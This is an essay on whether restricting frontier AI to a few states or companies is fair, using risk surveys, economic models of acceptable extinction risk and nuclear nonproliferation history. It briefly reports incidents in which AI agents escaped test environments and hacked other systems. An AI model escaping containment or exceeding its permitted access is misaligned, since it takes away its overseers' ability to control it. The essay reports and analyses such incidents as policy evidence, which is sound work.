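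O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for such probabilities, because the numbers hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. In mid-2024 they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and asked each to name their biggest worry. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use or misinformation, and 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction can still worry more about a harm that seems nearly certain, so these results are consistent with the 5 per cent median. But they suggest that claims of alarm across the whole profession are exaggerated.

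The surveys are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but poor evidence of how great it is, because forecasters can't build a track record on human extinction as they can on elections and wars.

### What tests and incidents add

Biological weapons are among the easier dangers to study, because experimenters can test whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This counts against the simplest fear, that a chatbot can turn anybody into a weapons-maker. However, a trial of that size could miss a modest effect, the models are now more than a year old, and a trained biologist might benefit more from them than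 a beginner would.

Anthropic's assessments of its newer models are more worrying. The company has one risk threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. These are a company's judgements about what its models could help someone do, and they do not show that anyone has made a weapon with one or that a would-be attacker could overcome the practical obstacles.

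Experts disagree about how serious those obstacles are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners. Seventy per cent thought AI already adds meaningfully to the risk that someone develops a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. But some insisted in their written answers that producing and spreading a pathogen is still the hard part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

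There have also been real failures of control. Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents show that two leading developers could not reliably contain their own systems, but not that the agents would have resisted being switched off. Hacking computers is also far less harmful than killing millions of people. Both companies are American, and an unequal regime would probably leave them free to continue.

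### Total risk and marginal risk reduction

The case for restricting a group of states depends on marginal risk reduction, which is how much that particular restriction lowers the probability of catastrophe. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, keeping frontier AI from Brazil might lower it by less than one percentage point.

If the exempt states have a probability *a* of causing a catastrophe, and the excluded states would independently have a probability *b* if left alone, then excluding them lowers the total risk by *b*(1 − *a*). With *a* at 10 per cent and *b* at 1 per cent, exclusion reduces the total from 10.9 to 10 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent comes from the exempt states, so the excluded states cannot reduce it by holding back. If *a* were 50 per cent, the benefit of exclusion would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 percentage points. The exempt states therefore have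 a weaker case for restricting others when they are more likely to cause a catastrophe themselves.

In reality the two groups affect each other. If exclusion removed a close competitor, the leaders might slow down and take more care, which would lower *a* as well. This is a serious argument for restricting China, whose best models are about seven months behind American ones according to an estimate Finke cites, but a weak one for restricting Malawi, which puts no competitive pressure on the leaders.

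Restriction can also make things worse. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists ways a pause could backfire, most of which also apply to exclusion. Work might move into secret programmes or to less scrupulous developers. Governments might accuse each other of cheating and end up in conflict. An exemption for national security could shift AI from civilian companies to the armed forces, where outsiders see less of it. If better chips and algorithms accumulated during the pause, AI could advance suddenly and more dangerously once the pause ended.

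Hardly any survey measures the marginal effect of restriction. Saeri and colleagues come closest, because they also asked experts to assume that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities then fell by nearly ten points, to 12 per cent. But the survey did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined a different policy, and there is no reason to think that many imagined forbidding most countries to train models. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures of 2 and 10 per cent compare slow and rapid AI progress for everyone, so they do not isolate the effect of excluding most countries either.

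Finke suggests that an expert council could estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years with a treaty in force and without it. This is the right comparison, and the council could make it separately for each group of excluded states. Taken literally, Finke's wording would end the treaty when it was doing the most good, but this is presumably a slip.

### Lives on both sides

Restricting AI to lower the risk of catastrophe may lead to more deaths from disease as well as lower incomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the same panel's forecasts of AI's benefits, made in June and July 2026. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill about 1.1 million fewer people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow.

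If that gap lasted from 2050 to 2100, rapid progress would save about 55 million people from these diseases. On the panel's other forecasts, slow progress would lower the chance of a catastrophe by eight percentage points. With today's population of 8 billion, such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the lower risk would save at least 64 million lives on average. The two totals are close, but both are crude, since the first covers only three diseases and the second assumes the smallest death toll that counts as a catastrophe. Many of the forecasters also doubted that new treatments would help much where poverty and weak health systems are the main problem. Still, anyone who counts only the lives a restriction might save leaves out the many people, mostly in poor countries, who might die of these diseases because of it.

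### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth.

In the simpler of two models that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets out, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. A year of life is worth *v* years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, and they consume about $40,000 a year each, so *v* is about 6. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

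*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the gain, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent, and society should stop at once. The decision depends on which risk figure is used, but Jones made up both, and no survey is precise enough to distinguish between them.

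How long society should keep using AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. Economists describe this with a number, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When *γ* is higher, well-being approaches a ceiling as income grows. With a risk of 1 per cent a year and logarithmic utility, the best choice in the model is to use AI for 40 years. Survivors would be 55 times richer, but there would be a one in three chance that nobody survived. With *γ* at 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a 4 per cent risk.

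In the second model, society faces the whole risk at once when it adopts the technology. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
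| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the last two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from it. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Caring more about the distant future makes society accept less risk if AI only brings wealth, but can make it accept more if AI also lengthens every future life.

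These models omit the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. They also treat a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, although many would think extinction much worse. Their main limitation for the question of unequal restriction is that a single planner decides for a society in which everyone has the same income, so nobody can keep the growth and leave others with only the risk.

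### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's 2019 paper on the vulnerable world gave advocates of restriction some of their best arguments, but his 2026 paper is more useful to their opponents. In it, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

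Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live, and superintelligence could keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would increase expected lifespan if the risk of killing everyone were below about 97 per cent, the point at which (1 − risk) × 1,400 equals 40. This limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

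The paper then allows for research that makes AI safer over time. Waiting lowers the risk of launching, but people die in the meantime. For most parameter settings, the best delay is no more than a few years. Bostrom would often favor moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they can study it directly.

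This reasoning counts only people who are already alive, as Bostrom acknowledges. Including future generations would make extinction far worse. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient decides about his own operation, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone.

Even someone who accepts the whole argument has little reason to oppose nonproliferation. If one careful project could cure ageing, people in other countries would need the cure more than their own projects, and every extra project could add to the risk. The argument counts against stopping everyone, but it counts against excluding some countries from running projects only if the owner of the cure would keep it from them.

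### A break-even point for the excluded

Jones's way of valuing life can also give a rough idea of what a restriction would have to achieve for the people it excludes. The figures below are an illustration and not a forecast. With logarithmic utility, losing a share *x* of income for good costs a person −ln(1 − *x*) units of well-being a year, and a year of life is worth *v* of the same units. If the restriction lowers the chance of everyone's death by *r*, the excluded gain *r* × *v*. They break even when

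*r* = −ln(1 − *x*) / *v*

The losses in this table are the ones estimated earlier, on the assumption that AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth.

| What the excluded lose | Cut in risk needed if *v* = 5 | Cut in risk needed if *v* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of income (always a year behind) | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
| A one in five chance of losing 14% (barred from building, with uncertain access) | 0.6 points | 1 point |
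| 14% of income (ten years without AI) | 3 points | 5 points |

In the earlier example, excluding states that posed a 1 per cent risk lowered the total risk by 0.9 percentage points. That reduction would more than make up for what people lose by staying a year behind. It would make up for a ban on building at the higher value of *v* but fall slightly short at the lower one, and it would fall far short of making up for ten years without AI.

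The formula simplifies a great deal:

- It assumes that the loss begins at once and never ends, so it overstates the burden on a country that later catches up.
- It leaves out lives that AI would have saved, which would raise the figures, and future generations, whose survival would lower them.
- It applies to the death of everyone. If a disaster would kill one person in ten, the restriction has to lower its probability ten times as much.
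- It assumes that no risk remains under the restriction. If a 10 per cent risk remained, the figures would be about a tenth lower.
- It works badly for very large losses, because *v* itself changes with income.

### Why poorer people may accept more risk

With logarithmic utility, *v* is lower for people with lower incomes. If it is 6 for an American who consumes $40,000 a year, it is about 5 for someone who consumes $15,000 and about 3 for someone who consumes $2,000. Because *v* compares the value of a life with that person's own income, a lower *v* doesn't mean that poor people's lives matter less. For a family living on $2,000, a 14 per cent rise might pay for a doctor or keep a daughter in school, while a richer family might buy a better car. The poorer family can reasonably accept a greater risk for that rise, as people do when they take dangerous jobs in mines or on building sites.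 Bostrom similarly concludes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, so it is in their own interest to have superintelligence sooner.

This argument works only if poor people receive the gains. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expects rapid AI progress to more than double growth in advanced economies, to 5 per cent a year in 2050. The median expert expects growth in emerging and developing economies to stay near the 6 per cent they averaged in the 2000s. If everyone shares the risk but the gains go mainly to the rich, it is a bad bet for poor people even if they are willing to take risks.

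The models also become unreliable at low incomes. If *γ* is 2 and the other figures come from the United States, *v* falls to zero at about $5,700 a year, which would absurdly mean that life is not worth living for a large part of humanity. The models give a good reason to expect poorer people to accept more risk, but not a reliable estimate of how much more.

### What standard of proof is fair

Courts demand more proof when a mistake would mainly hurt one side. In a civil case, the judge usually needs only to find a claim more likely than not, because an error harms either party about equally. A criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, because a wrongful conviction can ruin the defendant's life and does the state little harm. States that restrict AI are in a similar position to the prosecution. If they overestimate the danger, other countries lose income, and the restricting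 states may even profit from having fewer competitors.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows what can happen when governments act on poor evidence of a threat. The weapons that the American and British governments cited did not exist, and most of the people killed were Iraqis.

Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would still be too demanding. A guilty burglar who goes free can do only limited harm, but we might not have conclusive proof that AI can kill everyone until it is doing so. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expect smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before one kills a tenth of humanity. They may be right, but a policy of waiting for AI's equivalent of Hiroshima would work only if the first disaster were small enough for governments to learn from it.

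Developers also impose risks on people who have no say. Saeri and colleagues found that experts consider AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to its risks, and hold developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. A company that slows down for safety bears the full burden but gets only part of the benefit, so it has too little reason to be careful. Kenyans could suffer from an American company's accident or from an American ban without having chosen either. Fairness requires developers to show the people they endanger that their systems are safe enough, and governments that ban development to show that the ban makes the people it burdens safer.

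According to Scher and colleagues, Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and Anthropic continues to build AI. Amodei can answer that a careful developer makes a bad outcome less likely. But an Indian laboratory could say the same about itself, and outsiders would need evidence for either claim.

It also matters whose tolerance for risk sets the standard. In the survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61 per cent of those who answered both questions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. The respondents were American security professionals, whose idea of an acceptable risk may differ from a Ghanaian farmer's. A restriction that costs 14 per cent of income and lowers the risk of everyone's death by 4 points is worthwhile at the American value of *v*,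 which requires a reduction of only 2.5 points, but not at a *v* of 3, which requires 5. If the people who bear the cost have the lower *v*, the calculation should use their value.

More burdensome restrictions should also require stronger evidence. Inspecting large training runs burdens a country very little, so a plausible argument that inspections reduce the risk may be enough. Cutting a country off from AI for ten years would require published estimates of how much further this would reduce the risk, which the excluded states could examine and dispute. Those estimates should come from people with no stake in the answer, since O'Donovan and colleagues are right to be sceptical of assessors who could lose money or political influence.

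By this standard, joining the NPT required little evidence. Most of its members lose hardly any income by going without nuclear weapons, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of nuclear war makes membership worthwhile, and it was reasonable to join based on a guess. Advocates of an AI treaty who rely on the NPT's example are applying its low standard of proof to a restriction that may cost far more.

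States that impose restrictions could reduce the amount of proof they need by paying compensation. If they made up half of a 14 per cent loss, the restrictions would have to cut risk by about 1.5 points instead of 3 where *v* is 5, and by about 2.4 points instead of 5 where *v* is 3. Paying would also test their sincerity, because a government that really expects a ban to save its own people from extinction should be willing to spend a lot on it.

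## Whether the inequality is temporary and the powerful restrain themselves

A court may let a guardian manage a child's inheritance until the child turns eighteen. Few people object to this inequality, because the guardian has to spend the money for the child's benefit, account for it, and eventually hand it over. A guardian who kept the money would wrong the child even after investing it well. Defenders of unequal rights to nuclear weapons or frontier AI can argue in a similar way, without weighing the harm of denying access against the risk of catastrophe. But they would have to show that the inequality will end and that the privileged states accept real limits until it does.

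### Nuclear weapons as a temporary trust

In *Nuclear Enlightenment and Counter-Enlightenment* (2007), the international relations scholar William Walker found this idea in the diplomacy that produced the NPT. He asked how governments could claim that nuclear weapons prevented war when some states had them but made it more likely when others did. He also asked why states that renounced the weapons should expect the treaty to do more than entrench the advantage of the states that already had them.

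Walker first gave the familiar answer that the spread of nuclear weapons makes war harder to avoid. His second answer, which Foreign Policy In Focus reprints, was that the recognised nuclear states held their weapons as "a temporary trust, and a trust which could not be extended to other states". On this view, nonproliferation was a provisional rule that would apply until the permanent rule, disarmament, replaced it.

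The danger from new nuclear states explains why others should go without the bomb, but the idea of a trust also explains what the five owe them in return. The treaty is only loosely a trust, though, because nobody appointed the five as trustees, no court can remove them, and Article VI sets no deadline. Some of Walker's critics denied that the NPT was a contract at all, or that it was a disarmament treaty. Walker replied in *International nuclear order* (2007) that it is both. Historians may never settle what the five governments privately intended in 1968, but this matters less than it seems, because an obligation can bind someone who never meant to meet it, as a loan binds a borrower who never meant to repay.

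The five nuclear-weapon states have partly acted on their commitment to disarm. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today, mostly because of American and Russian cuts. But New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, has expired, and China is expanding its own. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that the United States plans to spend a trillion dollars on its nuclear weapons over thirty years, which suggests that it doesn't expect to give them up soon.

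### How the promise weakened

Tannenwald writes that the complaint that the treaty merely preserves the status quo grew after the Cold War, when non-nuclear states lost patience with an inequality they had tolerated. In 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, they obtained a document that for the first time named the elimination of all nuclear weapons as its goal. In 2000 the nuclear powers agreed to thirteen steps towards disarmament, but in 2005 the United States and others refused to acknowledge any obligation to take them. The nuclear powers have also rejected repeated proposals for a formal system to monitor disarmament.

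The non-nuclear states probably gave up their best means of holding the five nuclear-weapon states to their promise of disarmament when they agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995. While the treaty had an expiry date, they could make its renewal depend on progress. They had a good reason to agree, since more of their neighbours might have acquired nuclear weapons if the treaty had expired.

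### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's members hold a conference every five years to review how well it works. The eleventh ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted that the final document say Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward because he saw no consensus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving future reviews.

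The disarmament section had become much weaker before the talks collapsed. The five nuclear powers quarrelled in public about one another's arsenals, but Flatoff and Kimball found that they worked together to remove commitments to specific action. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the drafts and lists what was removed or weakened, including references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, and promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Also on the list is the principle that "indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession", which expresses something close to Walker's idea of a temporary trust in diplomatic terms.

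Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, said afterwards that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless. In a statement for a group that includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, Ireland complained that non-nuclear states had shown far more flexibility than the five nuclear powers.

The deletion is good evidence that the five are unwilling to call their possession of nuclear weapons temporary, fifty-six years after the treaty came into force. It changed no state's legal obligations, however, and a stronger disarmament section would not have resolved the dispute over Iran. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, concludes that rhetorical support for the treaty is strong but follow-through is weak. This record makes the NPT an awkward example for anyone who tells India or Brazil that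 exclusion from frontier AI would be only temporary, although it does not entitle any other state to nuclear weapons.

### Advantages that level off and advantages that compound

A temporary exclusion is easier to accept if its effects are temporary too. The effects of being denied nuclear weapons largely would be, because a small arsenal provides most of the deterrent value. Suppose each warhead has an independent one in ten chance of surviving a surprise attack and reaching its target. A state with 10 warheads has a 65 per cent chance of landing at least one on the attacker. With 50 warheads the chance is above 99 per cent, and another 500 add almost nothing. China kept at most a few hundred warheads for decades while the superpowers had tens of thousands. A state that went without nuclear weapons for twenty years could therefore gain most of the benefit soon after building its first few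 dozen warheads.

Hatz describes a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and could both gain from stopping further proliferation. Extra warheads matter much less than the first ones, though they must still have some value, or China would have no reason to build them now.

A lead in AI may grow instead. A better model can help engineers write software, design chips and run the experiments that produce the next model, and its profits can pay for more computing power. Suppose, with invented figures, that some measure of AI capability doubles every year in the leading countries while an excluded country stands still for three years. When the ban ends, the leaders are eight times ahead. What happens next depends on who improves faster:

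| After the ban | Leaders' advantage six years later |
|---|---|
| The latecomer doubles every 8 months, the leaders every 12 | None |
| Both double every 12 months | 8 times |
| The leaders double every 8 months, the latecomer every 12 | 64 times |

Even in the first case, a three-year ban leaves the country behind for six years after it ends. In the last case, the ban's effects keep growing after it ends on schedule. Eight times the capability need not mean eight times the wealth or military power, but the example shows why an end date is worth less for AI than for nuclear weapons.

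### Whether latecomers catch up

Knowledge spreads, and copying a discovery is usually easier than making it. With help from spies, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, concludes that even a project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas and have rivals close behind.

For much of 2026, the progress of Chinese AI companies seemed to confirm that the inequality is temporary. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap between the two countries had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year and fell to 6 per cent in June. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent, though it was published by China Daily, a state newspaper.

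More recent figures look very different. In late October, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, revised its index to include harder reasoning, more realistic software and science tasks, and more unpublished questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an article on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports that the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, now scores 65. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth. It ranked fourth on the old version, so much of the apparent change comes from the test. 祁 thinks the new version may have exposed a gap that easier tests hid.

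Estimates in months are easier to interpret than percentages of a score. Finke uses an estimate of seven months, which is close to the figure of up to nine in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). The lead has so far persisted without growing rapidly. 祁 suspects that it will widen as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, but it is too early to tell from a few months of results whether this has begun.

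China's record is also weak evidence of what would happen to a country that was actually excluded. Chinese companies never stopped training models. They had good engineers and many chips, and they could learn from American systems, partly through distillation (training one model on another's answers). American companies are now trying to prevent distillation. A treaty that barred Brazil from frontier training would deny Brazilian engineers the practice that kept Chinese developers close to the frontier.

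Because a lead in AI may compound, a promise of later equality is also harder to trust. A nuclear power can dismantle its warheads, but a country that has led in AI for ten years cannot hand back the industries, profits and military strength it gained from the lead. It would also have to keep its promise when other countries were least able to insist on it.

### Leaders continue and others stop

In this design, a few states or companies keep building frontier AI while everyone else does without. It is the closest of the AI proposals to the NPT, and it requires the excluded states to trust the leaders much as the non-nuclear states in Walker's account trusted the nuclear powers. It could be fair if the exemption were short, the leaders used it to make AI safer, and the others shared the benefits and could end the arrangement. Without those conditions, the excluded states would sacrifice more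 than the NPT requires while relying on a kind of promise that has worked badly under that treaty.

Some of the leaders say they want to restrain themselves. In September, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Amodei also fears that if careful developers gave up, they might leave AI to authoritarian powers. Karpf agrees that competition makes the dangers worse but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). A leader can be sincere about slowing down and still prefer a pace that keeps it in front. This is a good reason for someone other than the leaders to set the pace, and in November Amodei did propose principles for legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

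### One body develops for everyone

If a single international organisation built frontier AI, no country would have to trust another to build it. Governments considered the same solution for atomic energy in 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself. The authority would punish violators, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its few bombs once the system was working.

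The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and negotiate controls afterwards. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had the only bombs and the knowledge to make more. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll.

The plan would have ended in near equality, but until then the weaker side had to accept inequality and trust the stronger side to carry the plan through. The Soviet Union refused to extend that temporary trust. Fairness was not the only obstacle. Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* cites the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who note that Stalin had a bomb programme by early 1943. Revelations of Soviet spying then made it harder for President Truman to defend sharing control at home. Stalin might well have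 rejected even a fair plan, so this plan's failure is better evidence that rivals will not stop in the middle of a race than that the terms were unjust.

An AI version would face the same problem of who goes first. American companies would have to hand over their models and researchers before they knew that Chinese companies had stopped, or Chinese companies would have to stop while the Americans carried on. Finke adds that a global project might need unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful relative to any single state. If a treaty's restrictions could end only when a particular country joined the project, that country could keep the restrictions on everyone else by staying out.

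### Everyone stops above a limit

A common limit avoids the transfer that defeated the Baruch Plan, because nobody has to hand over a laboratory. It also slows the growth of the leaders' advantage, because they can no longer pull ahead by training ever larger models. It does not stop that growth completely, because algorithms would keep improving under the limit and the countries with the best researchers would gain most from them.

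Limits can also be unequal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving. Finke nonetheless counts the treaty, which lasted about fourteen years, as a relative success.

Most arms treaties say how a member may leave, but not how everyone will know that the restrictions have done their job. Finke examined eight arrangements, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the agreements on the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had succeeded. Finke's own proposal for AI has a clock:

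- The agreement lasts five years. In that time a new organisation works out the conditions under which states could safely relax the limit.
- Those conditions have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse, and severe damage to society, and the parties have to approve them.
- If the parties cannot agree on conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two more years or end it.

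The idea of settling the details later comes from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research first and left binding cuts for later. Finke would instead apply the restrictions from the start and leave only the conditions for lifting them to be decided later.

This is a better promise than Article VI for countries that must give something up, because it has an end date and the states that want to continue the restrictions have to win agreement for them. But the limit could lapse while AI was still dangerous, and companies that expected it to lapse could spend the five years preparing to develop AI rapidly once it ended. And if India or Nigeria were pressured to obey the limit without having signed, they would have no vote on when it ended.

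### OpenAI's November proposal

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits that would apply first to the companies in the lead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that AI should leave people in charge, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how far superintelligence surpasses them. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

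Altman and Brockman now write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This is a considerable change from 2023, when they and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". OpenAI also says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result.

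Under the proposal, a company that had to prove its safeguards before every advance would sometimes have to stop, so Stephen Downes (2026) goes too far in calling it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But according to Constantin, the proposal does not specify where the first limit lies, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In its present form it resembles Article VI, an unenforced promise by the powerful to move in a good direction.

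The proposal would still improve on the NPT in one way if somebody enforced it. A ceiling on the leaders would make their AI advantage level off, more like a nuclear one. In the earlier example, a country that was eight times behind and doubling every year would reach a fixed ceiling in three years. But if everyone except the leaders had to stay well below the ceiling, the gap would become permanent. Even if others could catch up, the gap would reopen each time the leaders raised the limit for themselves.

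### The design that fits the nuclear argument

The first design looks most like the NPT, and its supporters might cite the treaty as a precedent, but a regime that lets a few states keep extending their lead would lack most of what made the treaty's inequality easier to defend. The treaty's defenders justified the privilege of the five nuclear-weapon states by promising to end it, and their case was easier to make because the five states' advantage levelled off and peaceful uses stayed open. A single international developer would be fairer in principle, but it depends on a transfer that governments refused to make in 1946.

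The nuclear argument best supports a limit that applies to every state. The danger to third parties gives every state a reason to observe the limit, each state gains from the others' restraint, and nobody has to believe that a privileged state will one day give up its advantage. A limit with a review date and a vote for every country under it would also avoid the mistake that non-nuclear states arguably made in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

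Even this design can recreate the old inequality through its starting date. MIRI's draft would let owners keep models that exceed its limit if they had finished them before that date, just as five states kept the bomb because they had tested one before 1967. Unlike the bomb, a finished model can serve people in other countries, so its owners could offset much of their advantage by guaranteeing those people access until others had caught up.
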